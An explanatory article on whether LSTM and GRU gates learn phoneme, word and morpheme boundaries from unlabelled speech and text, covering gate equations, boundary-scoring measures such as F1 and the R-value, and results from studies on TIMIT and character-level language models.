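# Do LSTM gates learn word, sentence and entity boundaries without supervision?

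## How LSTM gates work and how a gate could mark a boundary

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent neural network. It processes a sequence one element at a time (a letter, a word, a slice of sound) and feeds its state from each step into the next as memory. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997. Unlike simpler recurrent networks, an LSTM has gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it recomputes at every step. The gates multiply what the network keeps in memory, what it adds to memory and what it passes on.

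Phonemes make up words, words make up clauses and sentences, and a text refers repeatedly to the same people and things. A gated memory looks well suited to this structure because it could hold information about the current word or sentence and drop it when that unit ends. To find out whether LSTMs learn to do this from text or speech without labelled units, researchers have mostly recorded the gates and memory cells of trained networks and compared the recordings with linguistic structure. Judging these comparisons requires the LSTM equations and a little arithmetic.

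### The equations

Most of these networks are language models. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a collection of probability distributions over the next symbol, one for each possible preceding string, with a special end symbol among the options. The symbols may be letters or words. Training goes through a text one position at a time and adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the symbol that actually comes next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 when the model gave the correct letter a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 when it gave 0.05. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained letter-by-letter models this way on the 3.3 million characters of *War and Peace*. The correct next letter always comes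 from the text itself, and no term in the penalty refers to words or sentences.

An LSTM layer consists of many units, often several hundred, and each unit has one memory cell and three gates of its own. At step $t$ the layer takes in $x_t$, a vector that stands for the current symbol, and $h_{t-1}$, its own output from the step before. From these it computes

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

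$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

and then, from those four, the new memory and the new output:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} \odot f_t + \tilde{c}_t \odot i_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the constants $b$, called biases. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each unit's gate acts only on that unit's cell. The forget gate $f$ controls how much of the old cell value is kept, and the input gate $i$ controls how much of the newly computed content, the candidate $\tilde{c}$, is added. The sum of these two amounts is the new cell value $c$. The output gate $o$ controls how much of the tanh of $c$ leaves the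 unit as its hidden activation $h$, which feeds the prediction and, one step later, all the gates.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler than the LSTM and has no separate cell. Its update gate $z$ blends the old activation with a new candidate, $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, and its reset gate $r$ controls how much of $h_{t-1}$ goes into the candidate. Karpathy and colleagues use this form, in which a high $z$ overwrites the old state. Cotterell and colleagues multiply the old state by $z$ instead, so a high $z$ keeps it. A report of "high update gates at word ends" therefore has opposite meanings under the two conventions.

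### How long a cell keeps its content

The line for $c_t$ refers back to $c_{t-1}$, which refers back to $c_{t-2}$, and so on. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, write the whole chain out:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

The cell state at step $t$ includes whatever was added at step $j$, multiplied by every forget gate in between. No gate exceeds 1, so an old item's contribution can shrink or stay the same but never grow.

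If a forget gate stays at 0.99, the cell keeps $0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$ of its content after 69 steps, or about a dozen English words if each step is a letter. If the gate then falls to 0.05 for a single step at the end of a word, only one twentieth of the remaining content survives that step, a loss that would take 298 steps at 0.99. Small differences in gate values near 1 have a large effect on how long content lasts. A gate at 0.9 looks much like a gate at 0.99 on a plot, but its cell loses half its content in under seven steps.

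Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, reduce this to one number per unit. They assume that no further input arrives and that nothing leaks in through the hidden state, so the forget gate stays at a constant $f_0$. The content then shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every $T = -1/\log f_0$ steps, or just under 100 steps when $f_0$ is 0.99. For a network reading real text, they use the unit's average forget gate value in the same formula. The average is a sensible summary of how long a unit tends to hold content, but it is a poor way to find boundaries. A gate that is at 0.99 on four letters and 0.05 on the following space has the same average, 0.80, as a gate that stays at 0.80 throughout. Over those five steps, the first cell keeps 5% of its content and the second keeps 33%.

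Whether a reset counts as learned also depends on the gate's starting value. *Understanding LSTM* (2019), a tutorial, describes giving forget gates positive biases so that they start near 1 and the cell does not forget before it has learned anything. Such a network has to learn its resets. Mahto and colleagues started the weights and biases of their baseline model close to 0, which puts a forget gate near 0.5 and halves the cell's stored value at every step, so the model has to learn to hold information for long. Gates near 1 also help training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the gradient, which measures how earlier steps affected the present error, then passes back through many steps without dying away, and that a well-trained LSTM can hold information for several hundred steps.

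### Why clearing a cell could lower the error

A reset reduces the penalty only if it improves the network's predictions. A made-up cell shows how it might.

Suppose one cell in a letter-by-letter model tracks the length of the current word so far. Each letter adds 0.2 (the input gate times the candidate), a space adds nothing, and the forget gate is 0.99. After "the", the cell holds 0.59. If the forget gate stays at 0.99 through the space, the cell holds 1.16 after "cat", almost the same as after an unbroken six-letter word, and the network will predict the chance of a space accordingly. If the gate instead falls to 0.05 on the space, the cell drops to 0.03 and then rises to 0.62 by the end of "cat", close to its value after "the". Words of equal length now give nearly equal values, so one set of weights can turn the value into a decent probability of a space throughout the text. Without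 resets, the cell keeps growing across words. After thirty letters it holds about 5, where tanh is already 0.9999, so another letter makes almost no difference to $h$.

The network could clear the cell by adding a negative candidate, but the amount would have to match what the cell held. Multiplying by 0.05 works for any content, so the forget gate is the natural place to look for a boundary signal. Clearing the cell helps only if its information is no longer useful after the boundary. A cell that tracks an open quotation mark should keep its value across spaces, so even in a network that segments perfectly, we would not expect every forget gate to drop at the end of every word.

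The forget gate was meant to solve roughly this problem of a cell state that keeps growing. The original 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing $f$ at 1. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) pointed out that on a continuous stream, with no outside signal to reset the network between subsequences, its state may grow without limit until the network breaks down. They added a gate that let a cell learn to reset itself at suitable times. LSTMs with this gate easily solved continual versions of benchmark problems on which every other algorithm they tried, including the original LSTM, had failed.

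An unreviewed re-implementation of one of these tasks, cybertronai's *continual-embedded-reber*, trains 12-cell networks only to predict the next symbol in a stream of strings from a small artificial grammar, run together end to end. Each string opens with B and then either T or P, and the same T or P must recur just before the closing E, between 6 and 17 steps later. Over five training runs, the networks with forget gates predicted the recurring letter correctly in 99.7% of strings on average, compared with 55% for those without and 50% for guessing. In the run with detailed figures, the overall size of the cell state late in the stream was about 29 with forget gates and about 295 without. Several units' forget gates fell close to 0 around the closing E.

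The average over all 12 units, however, stays around 0.7 throughout. The starting bias of 1 puts each gate at $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ before training, so anyone who plotted only the average would have concluded that training had changed nothing. The experiment is weak evidence about English because its language is tiny and each string ends in an explicit marker. But it shows that prediction error alone can produce a gate whose value falls where a linguistic unit ends.

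### Three claims that often run together

"The LSTM has learned word boundaries" can mean any of the following.

- A gate changes at boundaries. The evidence is a recording of $f$, $i$ or $o$.
- A cell value or a hidden activation signals boundaries. The evidence is a recording of $c$ or $h$.
- Someone can read boundary information from the whole layer. The evidence is a classifier that takes in all the units at once.

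None of these implies the others. For example, a unit could have a forget gate held at 0.5, an input gate held near 1, and a candidate value of 0.9 on a space and 0 on a letter. Its cell value would jump to about 0.9 at each space, then decay to 0.45, 0.23 and 0.11 over the next three letters. The cell value would mark every word end while the gates stayed constant, because the boundary information enters through the candidate.

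Karpathy and colleagues found a cell in one of their networks that starts each line of text at a high value and decays slowly with every character until the next newline. People have taken examples of this kind as evidence about gating, but the published plots show tanh of the cell value. A forget gate that clears the cell before a fresh write would produce this pattern, and so would a large candidate value passing through gates that stay steady. Distinguishing between these explanations requires recording the gates.

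A gate may also follow boundaries without affecting what the network computes. If a forget gate drops to 0.05 on a cell that already holds 0, the drop has no effect. Hidden activations are ambiguous too, since $h$ can jump at a boundary because the cell changed or because the output gate opened on a cell that had held the same value for fifty steps.

A classifier that uses the whole layer can find boundaries that no single unit marks clearly. For example, two units' activations might rise and fall together, except that at word ends one is 0.2 higher than the other. Neither unit is much help by itself, but a classifier that subtracts one from the other finds every boundary. Success with the whole layer is therefore the weakest of the three findings as evidence about gates, and much of the published evidence is of this kind.

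### What "without supervision" leaves open

In the broadest sense, "without supervision" means that nobody gave the network boundary labels, which is true of nearly every language model. But the text of *War and Peace* contains spaces, full stops and line breaks, and the network reads them like any other characters. A forget gate with a bias of 4.6 has a value of $\sigma(4.6) = 0.99$. If the space character has a weight of −7.5, the gate falls to $\sigma(-2.9) = 0.05$ at every space and so marks the boundaries between words. It is fair to say that a network that finds these weights in training has learned them without labels, but its gate is detecting a character, which a one-line program could also do.

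A stricter sense requires input with no visible delimiters. Experimenters can delete the spaces from a text, or use speech, where most words run into each other without a pause. The network then has to infer boundaries from which symbols or sounds tend to follow others. The forget gate may also react late, because its value at step $t$ depends only on the current and earlier symbols. In "thecatsat", the letters "the" might still turn out to be the start of "then" or "they", so a gate whose value drops only once the word has clearly ended will often drop on the first letter of the next word, or later. A scoring method that requires the exact position will count that as an error.

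"Without supervision" can also mean that nobody built segmentation into the architecture. Some LSTM variants include a switch used only to mark the end of a unit, and others tie their gates together so that whole groups of cells have to clear at once. Even if these networks are trained without labels, any phrases they find are partly a result of their design. To learn what ordinary training does to ordinary gates, we therefore need to look at the plain LSTM.

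An experiment can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The stream of grammar strings described above has no boundary labels and the network is a standard LSTM, but every string ends with the letter E.

### The measuring tools

The simplest comparison is to correlate the activations of a gate or cell with a sequence that is 1 at each boundary and 0 everywhere else. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and it is negative for a forget gate that falls at word ends. It takes little compute and can be calculated for each unit separately, but it only compares values at the same position, so a gate that reliably reacts one letter late can score near zero.

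A probe, also called a diagnostic classifier, is a small model, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to predict boundaries from a network's internal values. The network's own weights stay frozen. Training the probe requires boundary labels, so the measurement is supervised even though the network never sees the labels. The probe's inputs can be gate values alone, cell values or hidden activations. A good score shows that those particular inputs contain information about boundaries, but not that the network uses that information.

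Researchers score probes and other boundary detectors by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the detector's boundaries that are real, recall is the share of real boundaries that it found, and F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. Suppose a passage has 100 word boundaries and a detector marks 80 places, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.67. Plain accuracy would be misleading because boundaries are rare. If one position in five is a boundary, a detector that never marks anything is 80% accurate. At that rate, marking every position gives an F1 of 0.33, so low F1 scores are hard to interpret without a baseline.

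Correlations and probes only observe a trained network, while ablation changes it by setting one part to a fixed value, usually zero, to see which predictions get worse. If ablating one unit ruins the predictions just after word ends and leaves the rest intact, that unit was contributing to those predictions.

A heavier version removes a component from the design and trains the reduced network from scratch. Levy and colleagues did this with word-by-word language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among (lower is better). Their medium-sized LSTM reached 83.9. Removing the gates and the memory cell, which leaves a simple recurrent network, raised perplexity to 140.9. Keeping the gates but making the candidate depend only on the current word gave 80.5, slightly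 better than the full LSTM.

They then cut $h_{t-1}$ out of the gate formulas as well, so that each gate responded only to the current word. The medium model still reached 83.3, but the large one got worse, going from 78.8 to 82.9. Such a gate could react to a full stop or to a word like "because", but not to a boundary that can be identified only from the preceding words. So an LSTM can predict well without gates that track context, at least in word-by-word models of this size.

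## Phoneme boundaries in networks trained on unlabelled speech

Speech has no visible delimiters, so it allows the stricter test. Its smallest units are phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another ("cat" has three). Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, made the most direct comparison of gates with phoneme boundaries. They trained small LSTMs and GRUs on speech without phoneme labels and tried to locate the boundaries from the gate values alone.

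### From a recording to a list of boundaries

The speech came from TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences in which experts have marked the start and end of every phoneme. Wang and colleagues trained on 4,620 recordings and tested on another 1,680. They cut each recording into short frames, which usually start 10 milliseconds apart in this kind of work, and described each frame with 39 numbers that summarise its mix of low and high frequencies.

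The main network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. At each step it takes in one frame of 39 numbers and outputs an estimate of that frame, and training minimises the squared difference between the two. The frame passes through an ordinary layer of 64 units, then a recurrent layer of 32 LSTM or GRU units. A mirror image of these two layers turns the result back into 39 numbers. Passing 39 numbers through 32 units loses some detail, which the network can partly fill in from its memory of earlier frames. Training did not use the phoneme marks.

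To get boundaries out of this network, Wang and colleagues took one type of gate, such as the forget gate, and averaged it over all 32 units at each frame. They then calculated how much this average $\bar{g}$ changed from one frame to the next:

$$\Delta \bar{g}_t = \bar{g}_{t+1} - \bar{g}_t$$

They marked a boundary wherever this change exceeded a threshold and was larger than the changes just before and after it. If the average runs 0.60, 0.61, 0.70, 0.71, the changes are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.01, and the middle one is marked as a boundary if the threshold is below 0.09. A mark counts as correct if it falls within 20 milliseconds of a true boundary.

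### Why F1 misleads and what the R-value corrects

Phonemes are so short that 20 milliseconds is a generous margin. Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar (2009), in *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure*, calculated that 45% of the audio in TIMIT lies within 20 milliseconds of a boundary, so nearly half of marks placed at random would count as correct. A detector can therefore raise its recall by making more marks, with little loss of precision.

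In an extreme case given by Wang and colleagues, a detector that ignores the recording and marks a boundary every 40 milliseconds has a recall of 99.99%, because no moment is more than 20 milliseconds from a mark. Its precision is 55.13% and its F1 is 71.07, which would seem decent for a real detector.

The R-value, which Räsänen and colleagues proposed as a replacement, penalises surplus marks directly. With precision $P$ and recall $R$ as fractions, it is

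$$OS = \frac{R}{P} - 1, \qquad r_1 = \sqrt{(1-R)^2 + OS^2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{R - 1 - OS}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$$\text{R-value} = 1 - \frac{|r_1| + |r_2|}{2}$$

$OS$ is over-segmentation, the number of surplus marks divided by the number of true boundaries. The term $r_1$ is the distance from a perfect result, with full recall and no surplus, and $r_2$ is the distance from the nearest result in which every mark is correct. For marks every 40 milliseconds, $OS$ is 0.81, $r_1$ is 0.81 and $r_2$ is −0.58, which gives an R-value of about 0.305. Papers usually multiply the R-value by 100, and Wang and colleagues report 30.53.

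If a detector makes exactly as many marks as there are boundaries, its precision and recall are equal. In that case, an R-value of 80 means that about 77% of the marks are correct, and an R-value of 62 means that about 55% are.

### What the gates scored

The table gives the R-values that Wang and colleagues report, first for the original recordings and then for recordings with white noise added at about a quarter of the speech's power. Every gate signal in the predictor rows comes from a GRU's update gate.

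| Source of the marks | Clean speech | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, LSTM forget gate | 79.15 | – |
| Autoencoder, LSTM input gate | 70.75 | – |
| Autoencoder, LSTM output gate | 61.97 | – |
| Autoencoder, GRU update gate | 82.54 | 81.22 |
| Autoencoder, GRU reset gate | 78.94 | – |
| Clustering of similar frames | 81.61 | 80.41 |
| A mark every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 | 62.17 |
| Predictor with two layers, error only | 76.02 | 73.70 |
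| Predictor with two layers, error and gates | 79.94 | 79.16 |
| Predictor with four layers, error only | 76.10 | 73.65 |
| Predictor with four layers, error and gates | 83.16 | 81.54 |

The forget gate marks boundaries much more accurately than even spacing does. If it made the right number of marks, about 76% would be correct, compared with 56% for a mark every 80 milliseconds. The output gate does no better than even spacing. This fits the idea that boundary information is mainly in the gates that control how much memory a cell keeps. However, the output gate's poor score is for the average of the output gates, so individual ones could still follow boundaries closely.

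Clustering is the stronger baseline. It joins stretches of similar sound into segments without a neural network, yet it beats the forget gate by almost two and a half points. Among the single gates, only the GRU's update gate beats clustering, by 0.93 points. Scores on this task shift with small details of how boundaries are counted. Michel, Räsänen and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Blind phoneme segmentation with temporal prediction errors* that one correct boundary more or less per recording changes precision on the TIMIT test set by about 2.5 points. With no spread reported over repeated training runs, the GRU's lead of less than a point is too small to support a ranking.

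The gap between GRUs and LSTMs is larger, and differences in their memory may explain it. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition*, found that GRU memory changed more abruptly from frame to frame than LSTM memory. A burst of inserted noise affected the GRU for only a few frames, but its effect lasted almost to the end of the recording in some LSTM cells. Memory that changes quickly suits units as short as phonemes. However, Tang and colleagues examined memory values in networks trained on labelled speech, so this is only a plausible explanation for the gate scores.

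All the scores in the table, including the gate signal's 79.15, also depend on labels, because Wang and colleagues tried different thresholds and reported the best result for each method. The threshold determines how many boundaries the detector marks, and someone with only unlabelled speech would not know the right number. The test recordings contain tens of thousands of boundaries, so tuning a single threshold cannot account for the forget gate's lead over even spacing.

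### Networks that predict the next frame

Unlike a language model, an autoencoder is trained to reproduce the frame it has just received. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained networks to predict the next frame, which is the closest equivalent in speech to predicting the next letter.

The usual way to find boundaries with such a predictor uses its mistakes. Within a steady vowel the next frame is easy to guess, and at the start of a new sound it is harder, so a peak in the error suggests a boundary. This approach gave an R-value of 76.10 with a four-layer network. Wang and colleagues then added the gate signal to the error,

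$$I_t = (1 - w)E_t + w\,\Delta\bar{g}_t$$

where $E_t$ is the prediction error and $w$ sets the balance between the two. The score rose to 83.16, the highest in their experiments. They do not give the value of $w$ or a score for the predictor's gates alone, so it is unclear how much the error still contributed. The improvement does show that the gates of a network trained to predict carry boundary information that its error signal lacks.

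Their explanation is that the error curve is too smooth. At almost every frame the network predicts a few of the 39 numbers badly, so the total error rarely falls far and its peaks are poorly defined. The gates of different units tend to change together, which gives a sharper curve. Going from two layers to four also barely changes the error signal's score (76.02 to 76.10), perhaps because a better predictor makes smaller mistakes at boundaries too. The gates do not have this problem, and the combined score rose from 79.94 to 83.16 with the extra layers.

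Prediction error does not require an LSTM. Michel and colleagues, who borrowed the idea from earlier work on word boundaries in text, compared two LSTM predictors with a simple table of probabilities. To build the table, they sorted frames into eight categories and counted how often each category followed another at distances of one to six frames. Peaks in the table's error gave an R-value of 76.4 on TIMIT, while the LSTMs reached 74.6 on the same categories and 75.3 on the original acoustic features.

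They also noticed that their LSTM's error was partly a measure of how quickly the sound was changing. If a network learned only to repeat the last frame, its squared error would be the squared distance between neighbouring frames. The error would peak wherever the sound changed abruptly, even though the network had learned nothing about which sounds tend to follow which.

### Whether the memory clears

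If gates mark boundaries by clearing the memory, forget gate activations should fall at boundaries. The scores do not show that this happens, because the detector is designed to find rises in activation.

In the GRU, a rise in the update gate at a phoneme boundary is consistent with a memory reset, because Wang and colleagues use the convention in which a high update gate overwrites the old state. But in the LSTM, a rise in the forget gate means that the network keeps more of its memory. A brief reset could still produce the observed score. If the average forget gate is 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 over four frames, the largest rise comes one frame after the drop, well within the 20-millisecond margin. However, a gate that rises at each boundary and then declines slowly would score just as well, and its cells would keep their content when we would expect them to drop it.

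Speech synthesis, where a network turns text into sound, provides evidence of this second pattern. In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) trained an LSTM layer of 256 units on recordings of one British speaker and plotted how the average of all its forget gates changed over part of an utterance. The average peaked at phoneme boundaries and declined within each phoneme. Taken at face value, this means the layer as a whole kept the largest share of its old content around the boundaries, though a minority of cells may still have reset there.

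This network did not have to discover the boundaries, because its input at every frame included the identity of the current phoneme and its neighbours and the frame's position within the phoneme. Wu and King say that the match is unsurprising for this reason. Their experiment is useful mainly for showing that the direction of a gate's change matters, since a forget gate can follow boundaries closely without clearing the cell's memory.

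Wu and King also removed the gates one at a time and retrained the network. Listeners had no significant preference between the full network and a version missing either the input gate or the output gate. They preferred the full network to the version without a forget gate in 74.3% of comparisons, and preferred the reduced version in 20.3%. Removing the forget gate meant fixing it at 1, as in the original LSTM, so this result shows that the network needed some way to forget. A gate held at a constant 0.9 would also let old content fade, but Wu and King did not test one, so the result does not show that the timing of the forgetting mattered.

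### Phonemes or changes in sound

Phoneme boundaries tend to fall where the sound changes, so a gate that responds to any abrupt change will find many of them. The forget gate can detect such changes because its value depends on the current frame, whose 39 numbers usually consist of 13 measurements, the rate at which each is changing, and how fast that rate is changing. The feedforward layer below the recurrent one can combine these into a signal that is high whenever the sound shifts quickly in any direction. The gate would then need no memory or knowledge of English phonemes to find these boundaries.

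Yang and Tang (2024), in *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation*, tested how well acoustic change alone indicates phoneme boundaries. They converted each recording to a Mel spectrogram, which shows the energy in each frequency band over time, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. They compared frames 30 milliseconds apart, rather than the usual 20, because this spacing indicated phoneme boundaries better. They marked a boundary at each pronounced peak in the difference, using a threshold set on separate validation recordings. On TIMIT this gave an R-value of 88.4, more than five points above the best result with gates.

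That comparison depends on the counting rule. When two true boundaries lie less than 40 milliseconds apart, as 21.9% of those in TIMIT do, a single mark between them can be close enough to match both. This counts as two hits under a lenient rule and one under a strict rule. Yang and Tang's method scores 88.4 under the lenient rule and 82.8 under the strict one. Wang and colleagues do not say which rule they used, but it was almost certainly the lenient one, because the recall of 99.99% for marks every 40 milliseconds is impossible under strict counting.

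Kreuk, Keshet and Adi (2020), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Phoneme Segmentation*, trained a network without recurrence or gates to distinguish pairs of adjacent frames from random pairs from the same recording. It reached 86.02 on TIMIT. On Buckeye, a collection of conversational English, it reached 79.69, while their rerun of the gate method reached 74.83. Yang and Tang's spectrogram method scored 81.8 on Buckeye under the lenient rule, again the highest of the three.

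In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) still describe the spectrogram as a surprisingly strong baseline. Their method, which uses a large pretrained speech model and a small amount of labelled speech, scores 80.0 on TIMIT under the strict rule. The best system in their comparison that learned from TIMIT's labels scores 89.6. Labels therefore help, but the spectrogram baseline achieves most of the same performance with no learned knowledge of phonemes.

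Boundary scores are also a poor measure of how much a network has learned about phonemes. HuBERT is a large speech model whose internal values carry a lot of information about which phoneme is being spoken. Yang and Tang looked for abrupt changes in those values and got an R-value of 71.3 under the lenient rule, 17 points below the spectrogram's. HuBERT's values at each frame also reflect the surrounding frames, which blurs the transitions. Fitting a model that grouped the frames into recurring types of sound raised HuBERT's strict score from 68.1 to about 79, so much of the information was present but did not appear as abrupt changes.

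TIMIT's marks also favour detectors of acoustic change. A [t] usually consists of a short near-silence while the tongue blocks the air, followed by a burst when the tongue releases it. TIMIT transcribes the two parts separately, as Bharadwaj and colleagues note, so a detector that reacts to the burst is credited with a correct boundary in the middle of a single phoneme. Such a detector can miss real boundaries where one phoneme glides into the next with no sharp change, as between the [w] and the vowel in "we". Bharadwaj and colleagues' method, which also relies on differences between nearby frames, missed 57% of the boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and a sound such as [w] or [r].

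These cases suggest that scoring gates against each kind of boundary separately could distinguish the two explanations. *Interpreting and Evaluating Dynamic-Rate Speech Codec Boundaries* (2026) does this for six algorithms that divide speech into segments of varying length for compression. It scores them on the TIMIT test recordings against separate lists of phonemes, syllables, words, acoustic events and switches between voiced and unvoiced sound. A forget gate that also marked the glide in "we" and ignored the burst inside a [t] would be following phonemes, whereas one that did the reverse would be following the sound. Wang and colleagues report only one total over all boundaries, and they did not run an untrained network with random weights, which would show how much of the score comes from the input alone.

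## Word boundaries in character-level language models

In speech, a gate can find many boundaries by reacting to abrupt changes in the sound, but text without spaces has no such cue. The "c" in "thecat" is the same symbol as the "c" in "because", so a network can detect the start of a word only from which letters tend to follow which. Researchers have studied this in character-level language models, first through the models' errors and later through individual units.

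### Prediction error at the start of a word

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) showed that predicting letters is enough to reveal where words begin. He used a simple recurrent network, which feeds its 20 hidden activations back in as input at the next step and has no gates or memory cells. A program generated 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words and joined them into a stream of 4,963 letters, with no breaks between words or sentences. Each letter had a random five-bit code. The network went through the stream ten times, predicting the next letter at each step.

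The error of Elman's network was high on the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on. Several words could follow a complete word, but after the first two or three letters of a word there was often only one way to continue. Cutting the stream of letters at the peaks in the error would therefore recover roughly the right words. The "y" in "they" looked partly like the start of a new word because "the" is also a word. Elman also expected the opposite mistake, in which words that often occur together look like a single unit, and compared it to young children learning set phrases as single words.

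A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that the overall error can hide part of what a network has learned. Elman put the consonants b, d and g in random order and replaced them with the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu". The network predicted the vowels well and the consonants badly. But one of the six bits that coded each letter recorded whether it was a consonant, and the error on that bit stayed low throughout. The network had learned to predict when the next syllable would start, though not which syllable it would be. To do this, it had to keep track of how many vowels had gone by. A network with gates could use the same information to time a reset.

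Later researchers replaced Elman's squared error with two measures based on the model's probabilities. Surprisal is another name for the training penalty on a single letter. Entropy is the average surprisal that the model expects before it sees that letter:

$$H_t = -\sum_{x} p(x \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) \log_2 p(x \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If the model spreads its probability evenly over 16 letters, the entropy is 4 bits. If it gives one letter 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is about 0.19 bits. Entropy can therefore peak on the last letter of a word, one step before surprisal does.

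Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *Learning to Discover, Ground and Use Words with Segmental Neural Language Models*, measured how well this works with an LSTM of 512 units. They trained the network to predict the next character in text with the spaces removed, then cut the text at peaks in surprisal. The F1 was 55.0 on phonemic transcripts of speech to toddlers, 41.7 on the same speech in ordinary spelling, 31.2 on the Penn Treebank, and 31.7 and 28.7 on two collections of Chinese, which is written without spaces. A statistical model with no neural network, which looks for a vocabulary that makes the text probable, scored between 50.0 and 60.0 on all five.

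These scores count whole words, so they understate how well the method finds boundaries. A word is correct only if both its edges are correct and there is no cut inside it. If the method splits "do you see a boy" into "doyou see a boy", all three of its cuts are right and it misses one, which gives an F1 of 85.7 for boundaries. The F1 for words is only 66.7, because three of its four words are correct and the sentence has five. Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022), in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, report both scores for a different segmentation method, which reached 75.1 on boundaries and 43.6 on words. An F1 of 41.7 for words is therefore compatible with detecting boundaries fairly well.

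A better predictor is not necessarily better at finding words. Kawakami and colleagues also trained LSTMs on image captions, with and without access to the picture, and split the captions into words where entropy jumped. Access to the picture lowered the average surprisal from 1.55 to 1.42 bits per character but raised the F1 for words only from 34.4 to 35.0. In the speech experiments, too, a deeper predictor's error was hardly any better as a boundary signal.

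*BabyLM's First Words* (2025) applies the same method to language models trained on phonemes, with word boundaries removed and utterance boundaries kept. It places a word boundary where a cue peaks or exceeds a learned threshold. One cue is the probability of the end-of-utterance marker. Utterances end only where words end, and Morten Christiansen and colleagues found in 1998 that a simple recurrent network gave this marker a higher probability at the ends of words in general. A network trained with only utterance boundaries marked may therefore learn to predict word boundaries too.

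All of these cues come from the network's predictions, and any model that predicts letters can supply them, including a table of letter counts. The cues show that unsegmented text contains enough information to locate many words. Finding out whether a gate or a cell tracks those words requires looking inside the network.

### A unit that peaks at the ends of words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, examined a single-layer character-level LSTM with 256 units. They trained it on the first 7 million characters of a corpus of English Wikipedia text, with the spaces left in, and then ran the training text through it again. For each unit, they listed the five places where the hidden activation was largest. They could recognise a pattern by eye in about 40 units. One responded to closing punctuation,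 and another peaked where an ending such as "-ion" was likely to follow, as after "concentra".

The unit of most interest, called the word unit, often peaked on the last letter of a word. It also peaked inside longer words when the letters so far formed a word, for example after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". The peak came before the space, so the unit was not simply reacting to the space character.

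Kementchedjhieva and Lopez concluded that the unit was more likely to mark the end of a familiar pattern than to predict a space. Predicting spaces was a plausible role because the space is the most common character in English text, so a unit that helps to predict it would lower the error a great deal. But the unit did not peak at a closing bracket, where a space usually follows. Over the whole training text, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability that the network gave to a space was only 0.08.

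The low correlation of 0.08 also counts against Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's own interpretation, though. A reasonably good model gives a space a high probability at the ends of words and a low one elsewhere, so a unit that reliably peaked at the ends of words should correlate fairly strongly with that probability, whatever its function. This unit probably missed many word ends or peaked in many other places. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez do not report its correlation with actual word ends, and the direct evidence for their interpretation is a plot over part of one sentence and the list of five contexts. They also say they were lucky to find such an interpretable unit and warn that other networks may not have one.

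They then tested the layer as a whole with a probe, a second LSTM that read the hidden activations of the frozen language model. The probe had to divide words into morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning, such as "drink" and "ing" in "drinking". They trained and tested it on 2,275 word forms with known divisions, each placed in up to 15 contexts from Wikipedia. Its F1 for boundaries inside words was 53.3, compared with 86.5 for an earlier system that learned from labels and could also see the letters that follow.

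| Boundary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word, where a word could end ("drink+ing") | 76.6 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Inside a word, where no word could end ("dis+like") | 23.1 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
| At the actual end of a word | 98.5 | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The probe did well where the letters so far could be a complete word and badly where they could not. This suggests that the network learned about word endings and, as a result, some morpheme boundaries. The probe's mistakes, such as splitting "antenna" after "ant", fit this explanation.

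Context also seemed to matter. The probe marked a boundary after the "in" of "included" when it followed "the English term propaganda", where "in" could have been the next word. It did not mark one after the "in" of "intensely" when it followed "regions of", where the common word "in" would have been ungrammatical. These are only two examples, and the probe's own memory may have contributed to this sensitivity to context.

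The score of 90.9 at the actual ends of words cannot show that the network found words by itself, because it was trained on text with spaces. The network predicts the next character from its hidden activations, so if it predicts spaces well, those activations must contain information about where words end, which a probe can read out. The same would be true of any good language model trained on text with spaces, with or without gates. Removing the spaces before training would avoid this problem.

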